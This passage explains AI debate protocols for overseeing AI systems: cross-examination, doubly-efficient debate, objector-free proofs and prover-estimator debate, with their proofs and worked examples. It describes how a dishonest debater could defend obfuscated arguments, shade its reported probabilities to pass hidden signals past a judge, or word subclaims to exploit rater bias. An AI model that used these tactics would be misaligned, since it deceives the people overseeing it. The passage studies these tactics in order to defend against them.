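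Barnes and Christiano used this idea to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and can be checked by a computer in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

For example, suppose a network has 2<sup>100</sup> points, and a short program checks whether any two are joined. Can someone colour every point red, blue or green so that no two joined points match? Nobody could write down such a colouring, since it has about 10<sup>30</sup> entries.

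Suppose the claimant falsely asserts that a colouring exists. In an ordinary debate, the objector names two joined points and asks for their colours. The claimant can always reply "red and blue" without having an actual colouring. With cross-examination, the objector asks one copy of the claimant for the first point's colour and another copy for the second's. Neither copy is given the other's question, so each answer can depend only on the point that copy was asked about. The answers the copies would give for all the points therefore make up one fixed colouring of the whole network.

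Since no valid colouring exists, the claimant's colouring must give the same colour to at least one joined pair. An objector with unlimited computing power finds the pair and shows it to the judge, who reads two 100-bit labels and two colours. If the claimant randomizes its answers, the objector repeats a question until two answers conflict. When a valid colouring does exist, an honest claimant answers from it, and the objector can't find such a pair. Any NEXP problem can be rewritten as a colouring problem of this kind, so the method covers the whole class.

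### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for their experiments.

One way for human debaters to imitate cross-examination was backtracking. If a debater receives an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round in which the opponent made the original statement. The opponent settles what the statement meant, and the two replay the debate from there, with the questioner free to attack a different subclaim. A debate that finishes without backtracking has the same effect as cross-examination, since each debater could predict every answer they wanted to use. But a debater who is about to lose could backtrack indefinitely, so the method depends on good faith and on debaters telling each other in advance how they would answer. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because they only needed people to imitate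 a rule that would bind AI systems even without good faith.

The other substitute used a teammate. There are two teams of two, and one member of each leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, explaining what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner reads only the debate and notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate, sees both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

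Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a reader soon found a flaw. A debater who expects to lose should challenge even without grounds for suspicion, because her partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Penalizing wrong guesses would not fully fix this, since someone whose chance of winning is below 50% may still prefer to gamble. Another reader suggested yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning outright if Bob and his partner disagree, but noticed that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently.

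By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a simpler version in which the teammate, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the cross-examination questions directly. This rewards debaters for writing clear notes, but it also penalizes an honest debater whose teammate misunderstands the notes.

AI systems avoid these problems, but training them under cross-examination may be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all give the same answer and its opponent cannot predict that answer, which is hard because the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must choose the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, and teammates who each choose at random match only a third of the time. The researchers think the game has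 no equilibrium, meaning that under any set of strategies some player would gain by switching, so training might never settle.

### Why consistency does not expose an obfuscated argument

Cross-examination catches a claimant that contradicts itself, but a claimant can defend an obfuscated argument without doing so. In the RSA-2048 example, the objector can question any number of copies of the claimant about any number of ranges, and every copy will reply that the range contains no factor. These answers agree with each other even though one of them is false, and the claimant doesn't need to know which one.

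If the objector asks about the primality test instead, the copies can all reply that its proof contains a mistake they have not found, and their answers are again consistent.

The formal-logic recipe shows why questioning doesn't help. The claimant says that every step is true, and the false conclusion *F* follows from those steps, so he can accept all of them and *F* without contradicting himself. To show that he is wrong, the objector has to find the false step.

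The NEXP result avoids this difficulty only by assuming unlimited computing power. If exactly one of at least 2<sup>100</sup> joined pairs in the network has matching colours, an objector with ordinary computing power may be unable to do better than guess, which would give it less than one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of naming the right pair. Barnes and Christiano say that their rules, including cross-examination, do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, so the MA limit on bounded debaters still applies.

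Questioning can help when the claimant accepts a general principle that rules out its answer. In the debate about the two water pipes, the objector could get the claimant to agree that perpetual motion is impossible. The claimant would then have to deny that its answer allows a perpetual motion machine, and the objector has a good argument that it does. But the debate continues on only one disputed point, and under the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using in early 2020, the dishonest debater chose that point, as a deliberately pessimistic test. It could return the debate to its argument from Bernoulli's principle, where the objector could not find the mistake.

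Cross-examination therefore gives the claimant a burden of commitment. The claimant must say what it means when asked, and it loses if the objector can show that its answers conflict. A burden of demonstration would be much heavier, because the claimant would lose unless it could show that its answers were correct. The other burdens are the same as in recursive debate, and the objector still loses if nobody can locate the error.

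Courts use cross-examination in a similar way. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination* that its main goal is "higher-order defeat" of a witness's testimony, which means giving the court a reason to doubt that the testimony is good evidence rather than proving that events happened otherwise. Contradictions damage a witness's credibility, but a sincerely mistaken witness may tell the same false story every time.

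A claimant whose answers all pass inspection still has some freedom in choosing them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version in which the claimant reports a long series of probabilities, each of which must be accurate only within a certain tolerance. The claimant can shade every figure slightly in the same direction to signal something unrelated to the debate, such as the answer to another yes-or-no question. Each figure reveals almost nothing, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the claimant can still win. The paper's partial remedy is to have the objector look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This reduces the claimant's freedom but gives the judge more work.

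Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, keeps a related device in its last round, where the claimant answers without seeing the earlier debate, but it drops the exchange of counterarguments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and full cross-examination and still avoid obfuscated arguments.

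## Doubly-efficient debate: the claimant must write out the whole argument

In recursive debate, the claimant writes down only the disputed part of its argument, and an objector who doesn't know where the error is has to guess where to look. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, the claimant must write out every step before the objector replies, and each step must be small enough for a person to judge.

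Both debaters start from an agreed procedure for settling the question, in code or in ordinary language. Some of its steps are mechanical. Others call for human judgment, for example on whether a clause is ambiguous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these rules:

1. The claimant carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Where a step calls for human judgment, it writes what it predicts a person would say.
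2. The objector names one step that it thinks is wrong, along with the earlier results that the step relies on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those results. If the step is correct, the claimant wins. Otherwise the objector wins.

The main example in the doubly-efficient debate paper is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Small errors in legal text can be expensive, and the paper cites a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. Only people can judge whether a passage does what it should, so lawyers would normally have to read an entire contract to grade one draft. Suppose this takes 2,000 judgments of five minutes each, or about 167 hours. In the debate, the claimant predicts all 2,000 judgments, the objector disputes one, and a lawyer spends five minutes making that judgment.

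*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the problem to the career of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but drafted many of its laws. A few key phrases that the laws' sponsors did not notice gave him enormous power. The remedy would be an opponent equally skilled at reading statutes who gains by pointing out such phrases.

### Efficient for the debaters and for the judge

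The name refers to two costs. Let *T* be the number of steps in the agreed procedure.

- **The honest debater's work** grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, so winning the debate takes little more effort than solving the problem. The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in a long record, and for a million steps it is about 20.
- **The number of human judgments** is a fixed constant that does not depend on *T*. Under the rules above, it is at most one.

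The basic theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. It then guarantees that the honest side wins every time within these limits, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theory, the honest side might have needed unlimited computing power too.

The protocol needs little human time because only the judge consults people. The debaters predict human judgments from what they have learned, so a wrong prediction takes up human time only if the objector disputes it. After training, the two models still debate, but no person takes part. The user accepts the claimant's answer unless the objector points out a flaw, so the objector still loses by default.

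The claimant can propose a solution found by any method, add a justification, and write out only the check, because the agreed procedure does not have to find the answer. If a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, the claimant might propose a plan for reviewing the literature and justify each part of it. The procedure is then to check the justification and carry out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same guarantees hold for any solution people could verify by completing such a check.

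The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits a judge must inspect. If the claimant writes out a calculation with *m* logical operations, the objector can name a faulty one in log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, and the judge then reads three more bits, for the operation's two inputs and its output. That makes 23 bits for a million operations. They prove that, for any problem debate can settle, the number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length. They also prove that when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

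### Why obfuscation stops working

An honest objector can carry out the agreed procedure itself and compare its record with the claimant's. At the first line where they differ, the claimant must have made a mistake, because everything that line relies on is the same in both records. The objector finds the error without guessing, and with about as much work as the claimant put into writing the record.

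In recursive debate, a claimant defending the false claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than itself could assert that neither half of an enormous range contains a factor. Doubly-efficient debate does not allow that assertion as a single step, because no person can judge it. If the agreed procedure is to try every possible divisor up to the square root, the claimant would have to write out about 10<sup>308</sup> divisions, which is impossible.

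An honest claimant who says that RSA-2048 is composite has a much easier task. It proves that the primality test is valid and then writes out the test, which consists mainly of squaring a 617-digit number and taking a remainder, repeated about 2,000 times. This comes to roughly a billion single-digit operations, which a computer can easily write out. A dishonest objector must now name one step instead of saying that there is a mistake somewhere, and it loses when the judge finds that step correct.

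The objector therefore still has to locate an error, and loses if it names none. But if the record contains an error, a competent objector will be able to name it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that repeatedly splitting the computation in half, as in recursive debate, also works if both debaters can run all of it, because the objector then knows which half is wrong. The judge has to read more than when the claimant writes everything out, since the memory contents at each midpoint may be long. Both versions defeat obfuscation because the procedure consists of steps that people can judge and is short enough for the objector to carry out in full.

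### When human judges disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed or a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which each human judgment has some probability of being "yes".

Irving and colleagues had left a difficulty open here: a claimant could pick outcomes that were each plausible but would almost never occur together. The new rules prevent the claimant from picking them:

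1. At each step, the claimant states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total exceeds 1.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the answer is yes. Otherwise it is no. The claimant continues from there.
4. The objector can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to people many times. The claimant loses if the share who say yes is too far from its figure, and otherwise wins.
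5. If the objector never stops the process, the final step decides the debate.

For example, if the two numbers are 0.70 and 0.55, they add up to 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25. If the claimant has stated a probability of 0.75, the answer is yes, because 0.25 is below 0.75. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot control it.

In the caffeine review, the claimant might estimate a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a study's methods, and so exclude the study. If the objector disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters about that study alone.

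Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long procedure, so the theorem needs a further condition. The procedure must be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no human probability changes by more than some amount δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times δ. Two cases show how much *K* can vary:

- Suppose 1,000 judgments must all be yes. If the probability of each falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that all are yes falls from 100% to 37%. *K* is about 1,000.
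- Suppose a majority of 1,000 judgments must be yes, and each has a 90% probability. That probability would have to fall to around 50% before the majority was in doubt. *K* is below 2.5.

The number of human judgments grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, and the honest debater's work with *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*. The number of judgments stays constant only if *K* does not grow with the length of the procedure, and the method saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Prover-estimator debate later imposes a related condition, called stability. If the procedure gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, an honest claimant has at least a 60% chance of winning, and a dishonest one at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

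The theorem shows that the number of human judgments need not rise with the length of the argument, but its constants are far too large to use in practice. With *K* = 1, the published rules require the judge to measure a disputed probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million human judgments. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 400.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol for noisy judgment with somewhat different constants and takes random numbers from an outside source rather than from the two debaters.

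People can share a misconception as well as disagree at random. If most raters share one, this protocol rewards the claimant for predicting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human answers are consistently wrong on some questions. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgment very accurately on any question, which they acknowledge may overestimate AI systems' ability.

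### Doing without an objector

Once the claimant has worked through the whole argument, the objector's only job is to tell the judge where to look. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the judge could do without the objector. They point out that debate may be unrealistic in requiring two AI systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. They put the entire burden of proof on a single claimant, which must prove its answer to the judge through an exchange of messages. If it cannot complete the proof, the judge rejects the answer.

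Cryptographers have long had such interactive proofs for ordinary computations. Human judgment is harder to handle because nobody can write down its rules. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient method of this kind works for every procedure that consults an outside source of answers. When the result depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which a few checks are enough, and find two.

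**The procedure is robust.** Its result must stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The method then works as follows:

1. The claimant runs the procedure and records every question that calls for human judgment, with the answer it predicts.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It can't alter any entry later without the judge noticing.
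3. It proves by a standard cryptographic method that it knows a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks about 2/ε entries at random. The claimant reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to people. One wrong answer is enough to reject the claim.

To reach a false result, the claimant must get more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. If ε is 1% and the judge checks 200 entries, it misses every wrong one at most 13% of the time. With 600 checks, this limit falls to 0.24%. These limits don't depend on the length of the record. The claimant must finish the record before learning which entries the judge will check, because otherwise it could put its errors elsewhere.

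The fingerprint is secure only against a claimant with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have another version that is secure against one with unlimited computing power, but it needs more human judgments when later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

They consider robustness a natural requirement because a conclusion that one mistaken person could overturn is not worth much. They also suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 claims to be true, and 100 people are asked about each claim. A dishonest claimant can change the result by falsifying about 50 of the 100,000 answers, all on the same claim. That is 0.05% of the answers, so the judge would need around 4,000 checks, four times as many as when one person is asked about each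 claim. The calculation is the same however many people answer each question.

The robustness condition excludes the typical obfuscated argument, which depends on a single error, but it also excludes honest arguments that need every step. Chen and colleagues have not tested the method in practice or determined which realistic tasks are robust enough.

**The source of answers has a simple mathematical structure.** Here the procedure can be arbitrarily fragile, but the answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at most at *D* points. The claimant fits one polynomial to its list of questions and another to its list of answers, and commits to both. The judge picks a random point, asks for the value of each polynomial there, and queries the source once to check that the second value is the correct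 answer to the first. Even one wrong answer in a million would make the claimant's answer polynomial differ from the correct one at almost every point, so this one query will almost certainly expose the error.

Any database can be converted into this form, and Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example. No known method does the same for human judgment. A randomly chosen point would also rarely correspond to a question a person could understand.

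Another option is to certify the answers themselves. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that whoever supplies an answer also sign it digitally. The claimant can then prove that it holds a complete record of genuine answers leading to its result, and the judge does not have to ask any of the questions again. This requires neither an honest objector nor a robust procedure, but everyone must trust the signer. It suits a laboratory instrument or a database better than a person. An AI system can predict a doctor's answers but cannot forge her signature, so she would have to answer every question herself, which would take up the human time that debate was supposed to save.

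### The cost of writing everything out

In recursive debate with *q* subclaims per step and *d* levels, the claimant writes about *q* × *d* subclaims. In doubly-efficient debate, it must write out all *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps at the ends of the branches. The last column of the table assumes the claimant writes 1,000 steps per second.

| Subclaims per step (*q*) | Levels (*d*) | Subclaims in recursive debate | Steps in a full write-out | Time for the full write-out |
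|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 billion | 4 months |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 billion years |

The judge still checks only one step in every case. The debaters do the extra work, and the honest objector has to do about as much work as the claimant. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the full write-out a "significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate. Writing out the whole argument also keeps the method within the MA limit on what bounded debaters can establish.

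A million steps would be manageable for many tasks, but an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can check is enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether a checkable version must exist. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so anyone who accepts the thesis should expect that steps people can check can reproduce the AI's reasoning with polynomial overhead.

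But a polynomial can grow very fast. The post gives the example of *n*<sup>100</sup>, which for *n* = 10 is a 1 followed by 100 zeros. A large gap between the length of the human version and the model's own work could arise through learning, since a model may keep a rule of thumb and discard the training data that supports it. Doubly-efficient debate guarantees that the honest debater's work is close to the length of the human version. That doesn't help if the human version has to go through a trillion training examples and the model applies its rule in a thousand steps.

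The claimant could instead write out a short version of its reasoning and expand only the step the objector disputes, but that brings back recursion and the problem of obfuscated arguments that comes with it.

### Testing the claimant with planted questions

The post explores a way to keep the short version by making the claimant show that it can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. In the RSA example, the objector could multiply two large primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the claimant, which doesn't know the primes, about the factors of the product. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the objector can move the debate to the new number and use the primes to prove the copy wrong.

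For this to work, the objector must be able to plant questions whose answers only it knows, and the claimant must be unable to tell them from real ones. Neither is always possible. Suppose the task is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into one fixed output. If the function is good, nobody can find such an input, so the objector cannot plant a question with a known answer. If the output may vary from question to question, the objector can easily plant one by picking an input, running the function, and asking which input produced the result.

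A simpler problem, raised by a reader, is that the copy could just say it doesn't know. Under the proposed rules, the objector must then return to the original argument and pick a step, which is where it was stuck before. One of the researchers replied that repeated admissions of ignorance would count against the claimant only if the planted questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that they did not know how to express this condition usefully. They were already preparing a different protocol, which they said had better properties.

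## Prover-estimator debate: the claimant must show the objector's probabilities wrong

Prover-estimator debate returns to recursion, so the claimant again writes down only the parts of its argument that the debate reaches. The objector now only assigns a probability to each subclaim, instead of picking one to attack, and the claimant has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

When the protocol first appeared, Brown-Cohen and Irving described it plainly in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the theory after finding an error in the definition of stability (ρ), which measures how strongly small errors in the subclaims can change the verdict on the main claim. The rules and figures below follow the corrected version.

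### The rules

The aggregator, the number of levels *d* and the value of ρ are settled in advance. A debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant answers the main question yes or no.
2. The objector states a probability that the correct answer is yes. The system draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and the claimant earns 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> if the draw matches its answer.
3. The claimant splits the claim into *q* subclaims. It also says whether the objector's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
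4. The objector assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
5. The system draws an answer to each subclaim from these probabilities and applies the aggregator, which returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. If the claimant said "too low", it earns this result minus the objector's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed. If it said "about right", it earns nothing.
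6. The claimant picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
7. After *d* levels, the claimant says whether the objector's probability for the last subclaim is too low, too high or about right. Human judgment then takes the place of the aggregator's result in the reward rule.

The stake is 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when a human judges. The objector loses whatever the claimant earns.

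Step 5 checks whether the objector's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the objector gives the main claim a 20% chance, then rates the subclaims so that the aggregator returns yes 70% of the time. A claimant that said the 20% was too low earns half the stake on average. The claimant must name the direction before it sees the new ratings, so it cannot wait for an inconsistency to appear and then point it out.

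This game has no outright winner or loser, so completeness and soundness describe the claimant's reward. Completeness means that an honest claimant with a true answer can count on a certain minimum reward, and soundness means that a claimant with a false answer receives about zero on average.

### A worked example

The table's example is a claim that rests on four subclaims, all of which must be true, with one level of decomposition and ρ = 4. The first draw is then worth 1/16, the consistency check has a stake of 1/4, and the human judgment has a stake of 1. The claimant answers yes in every row.

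| The subclaims | Rating of main claim | Rating of each subclaim | First draw | Consistency check | Human judgment | Claimant's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is false, nobody knows which | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| All are true | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | **1/16** |
| All are true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | **1/4** |
| All are true | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | **1/4** |

The first row shows an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the main claim is false, so the objector rates it 0. The first draw always comes out no, and the claimant's yes earns nothing. The objector then says that exactly one subclaim is false and is equally likely to be any of the four, so each has a 3/4 chance of being true. Every draw from these ratings contains one false subclaim, so the aggregator returns 0. This matches the earlier rating, so the consistency reward is 1/4 × (0 − 0) = 0.

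The claimant must now pick a subclaim. Suppose it says that the rating of 3/4 is too low. The subclaim is true three times in four, and the claimant then earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. It is false one time in four, and the claimant then loses 3/4. The average is 3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0. If the claimant instead says "too high", every sign reverses and the average is still 0.

In the second row, every claim is true and the objector gives each a rating of 1. The draw always comes out yes, which earns the claimant 1/16. The claimant can't earn any more because the ratings are correct.

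In the third row, the objector lies about the main claim and then tells the truth about the subclaims. The aggregator returns 1, whereas the objector had said 0. The claimant said "too low" and so earns 1/4 × (1 − 0) = 1/4.

The objector could still rate the main claim 0, as in the fourth row, by pretending that one unknown subclaim is false and rating each subclaim 3/4. These ratings are consistent, but the claimant can pick any subclaim and say "too low". Human judgment confirms this, and the claimant earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Spreading the doubt unevenly doesn't help the objector, because the doubts about the four subclaims must add up to at least 1 to justify a rating of 0 for the main claim. At least one doubt is therefore 1/4 or more, and the claimant will pick that subclaim. The objector does better to admit that a true claim is true and lose 1/16.

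The objector's ratings have to reflect how the subclaims depend on each other. If it gave each of the four an independent 3/4 chance, all four would come out true in 81 of 256 draws, about 32%. That conflicts with a rating of 0 for the main claim, and a claimant that said "too low" would collect about 0.079, more than an honest claimant earns with a true answer. The rules avoid this by letting each rating depend on the earlier outcomes. The objector rates the first subclaim 3/4. As long as each subclaim comes out true, it rates the second 2/3, the third 1/2 and the fourth 0. Once one comes out false, it rates all the remaining ones 1, so exactly one subclaim is false in every draw.

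Adding another level of subclaims changes little for a dishonest claimant. With four subclaims under each of the original four, there are 16 endpoints, one of them false. The objector rates the main claim 0, each of the original subclaims 3/4 and each endpoint 15/16. These ratings are consistent with one another, and the claimant still averages 0. In recursive debate, the claimant would have won 15 debates out of 16 with the same argument.

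### Where the burden falls

In prover-estimator debate, the objector only has to report that there is an error and that it could be anywhere, whereas in recursive debate it had to guess where the error was. The claimant would have to know more than that to gain any reward. If nobody can find the error, the claimant cannot show that a probability of 3/4 is wrong, so it gains nothing.

The RSA-2048 example works the same way. The claimant again splits the range in which the smaller factor must lie into two equally likely parts, and claims of each part that it does not contain the factor. The objector gives the main claim probability 0 and each of these two claims probability 1/2, and adds that exactly one of the two is false. If the claimant could guess which part contains the factor better than chance by a useful margin, and keep doing so at each further division, it would be well on its way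 to factoring the number.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give a less mathematical example from code review, in which a submission puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author could easily say where. Under the new rules, the reviewer can give the function a low chance of working without naming a faulty line. The author then has to provide evidence that this estimate is unreasonable, such as a good set of tests.

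The objector cannot win by denying everything, because it is penalized for ratings that are too low. In the earlier example with four subclaims, one of them false, the objector could rate all four 0, which agrees with its 0 for the main claim. But the claimant can then pick any subclaim and say "too low", and human judgment will support this three times in four. The claimant earns 3/4 on average, twelve times what an honest claimant earns with a true answer.

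Like the defendant who pleads self-defence in the murder trial, the objector must first put its doubt on the record. It does this by stating a probability, and it is penalised if that probability is unreasonable. The claimant then bears the burden of proof.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because one can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples she had used to introduce the problem. How much the protocol achieves depends on how many honest claimants can still earn their reward, which they can do only if their arguments are stable.

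### The objector must know what the claimant knows

In the first row of the table, neither debater could find the false subclaim. Suppose instead that the claimant knows it is the third one and the objector does not. The claimant picks the third subclaim, says that its rating of 3/4 is too high, and earns 3/4 when human judgment confirms this. The claimant therefore gets a large reward for exposing a mistake in its own wrong answer to the main question.

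A reader of the post asked about this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics and similar computing power, as when both are copies of one model. He thought that if the objector can also see the claimant's reasoning or context, the claimant should not be able to hide anything from it. He expected that a stronger or very different model, as claimant, could navigate some arguments that the objector could not defend against. He wrote that any protocol of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

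A claimant can also exploit predictable human error. The same comment thread gives the example of raters who always find negatively worded claims improbable. Suppose the right answer to the main question is yes and all four subclaims are true, but the claimant answers no and has worded one subclaim so that raters will reject it.

- If the objector rates everything 1, the claimant picks the badly worded subclaim, says "too high", and earns 1 when the raters reject it.
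- If the objector foresees this and rates that subclaim 0, the aggregator returns 0, which conflicts with the rating of 1 for the main claim. The claimant had said that this was too high as well, and earns 1/4.

Either way, the false answer earns at least four times the reward an honest one normally would. The objector could avoid this only by rating the main claim 0 before seeing the wording. Irving answered that debate is a shortcut to the conclusion people would reach if they judged every step of the full argument. If their biases would make that conclusion wrong, debate has the same problem, although he thought some protocols might be robust to some kinds of bias.

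### Probabilities that nobody can refute

The right ratings for the objector to give were obvious in the examples. But in a real debate the claimant chooses the subclaims, and some may be far too hard for either debater to evaluate. The soundness proof uses an idea from the theory of prediction to show that good ratings always exist and that the objector can compute them without solving the subclaims.

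A patient either survives for five years or does not, so it is hard to say what would make a forecast of 70% correct. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose judging forecasts by whether anyone could refute them. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts survival. The board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. The outcomes are either all real or all drawn at random from the program's probabilities. If the board cannot tell which, it has no evidence against the program.

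More exactly, one fixes a set of tests, each of which looks at a case and its outcome and either accepts or rejects. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the set,

|Pr[the test accepts a real outcome] − Pr[the test accepts a drawn outcome]| ≤ ε.

The board might see only the files, or also the predicted probabilities, or it might be able to query the program about other patients or read its code. Debate needs the version where the board sees the files and the probabilities, because the claimant sees the objector's probability for each subclaim before choosing a subclaim.

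An example from Dwork and colleagues also applies to obfuscated arguments. Suppose every outcome is already determined, with half the individuals certain to have a positive one and half certain not to, and no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 1/2 for everybody then passes every feasible test, although it is off by 1/2 in every case. A subclaim is likewise either true or false, so the objector's probability of 3/4 is never exactly right, but the protocol requires only that the claimant be unable to improve on it.

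Passing such tests means being well calibrated on every group of subclaims they can pick out. Consider all the subclaims, across many debates, that the objector gives a probability of 3/4 and the claimant challenges as "too low". If three quarters of them are true, the claimant's gains and losses on them cancel.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if a circuit of size *s* can compute each test, a circuit of size about *s*/ε<sup>2</sup> can make predictions that pass all of them, however complicated the process behind the outcomes. The computation the objector needs can therefore depend on the claimant's sophistication rather than the difficulty of its subclaims. Deliberately picking intractable subclaims does not help the claimant, because they are intractable for the claimant too and so do not improve its tests.

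### How the proof builds the objector

The objector has to predict a whole pattern of answers, because it matters how the answers to the subclaims are related. With four subclaims there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 patterns. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the theory from yes-or-no outcomes to ones with many possible values. The basic method they describe is to correct the predictions using any test that can tell them from reality, and to stop when there is no such test.

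Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this method to debate:

1. Fix the claimant's strategy.
2. Start with an objector that gives all 2<sup>*q*</sup> patterns the same probability.
3. Look for a test that tells the objector's patterns from the true ones, with an average difference of at least δ. The tests are small programs that may consult the claimant. One of them, for instance, has the claimant choose a subclaim and a direction, and computes the reward.
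4. If there is such a test, shift the probabilities against it. Patterns on which the test gives high scores become more probable if the true answers score higher than the objector's, and less probable if they score lower.
5. Repeat until no test succeeds.

This is online gradient descent, a standard method that makes a small correction after each error. By a known theorem, every test fails after at most 9 × 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections. With four subclaims and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.44 million corrections.

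The finished objector is the list of these corrections. It assigns probabilities to a new set of subclaims by going through the list and querying what the claimant would do at each entry, without having to work out whether any subclaim is true. The proof therefore needs an objector that can query the claimant.

Such an objector leaves the claimant with almost nothing to earn except the reward for the first draw:

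- **The first draw.** The claimant cannot distinguish the drawn answer from the correct one. On average, the draw therefore matches the claimant's answer about as often as the claimant is right.
- **The consistency checks.** Replacing the objector's drawn answers with the true ones changes the claimant's average reward by at most δ. The aggregator then returns the true answer to the claim above. The objector's earlier rating of that claim was itself indistinguishable from the truth, so the claimant can gain at most another δ by saying that it was too high or too low.
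- **The human judgment.** The same reasoning applies, with the judge supplying the true answer. In this round the claimant answers without seeing the earlier debate, so, as under cross-examination, it cannot tailor its answer to the path the debate took.

The errors add up to roughly (2*d* + 1)δ. Setting δ = η/(2*d* + 1) keeps the total below a chosen tolerance η, and the claimant's average reward is then at most

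Pr[the claimant's answer is correct]/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

In the example with ρ = 4 and one level, a claimant that answers 60% of the questions correctly earns at most 0.6/16 + η, or 0.0375 + η. A claimant that is always right and uses arguments of the required kind earns at least 0.0625.

### How large the objector has to be

The proof gives an objector of size O(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>). Here *n* is the length of the question, and size counts computation steps, each of which may be a query to the claimant. The factor *qn* comes from tests that must read *q* subclaims. There are up to about 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections, each covering 2<sup>*q*</sup> patterns, and the paper adds another factor of 2<sup>*q*</sup> for writing out the full set of probabilities. Substituting for δ gives the factor *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>.

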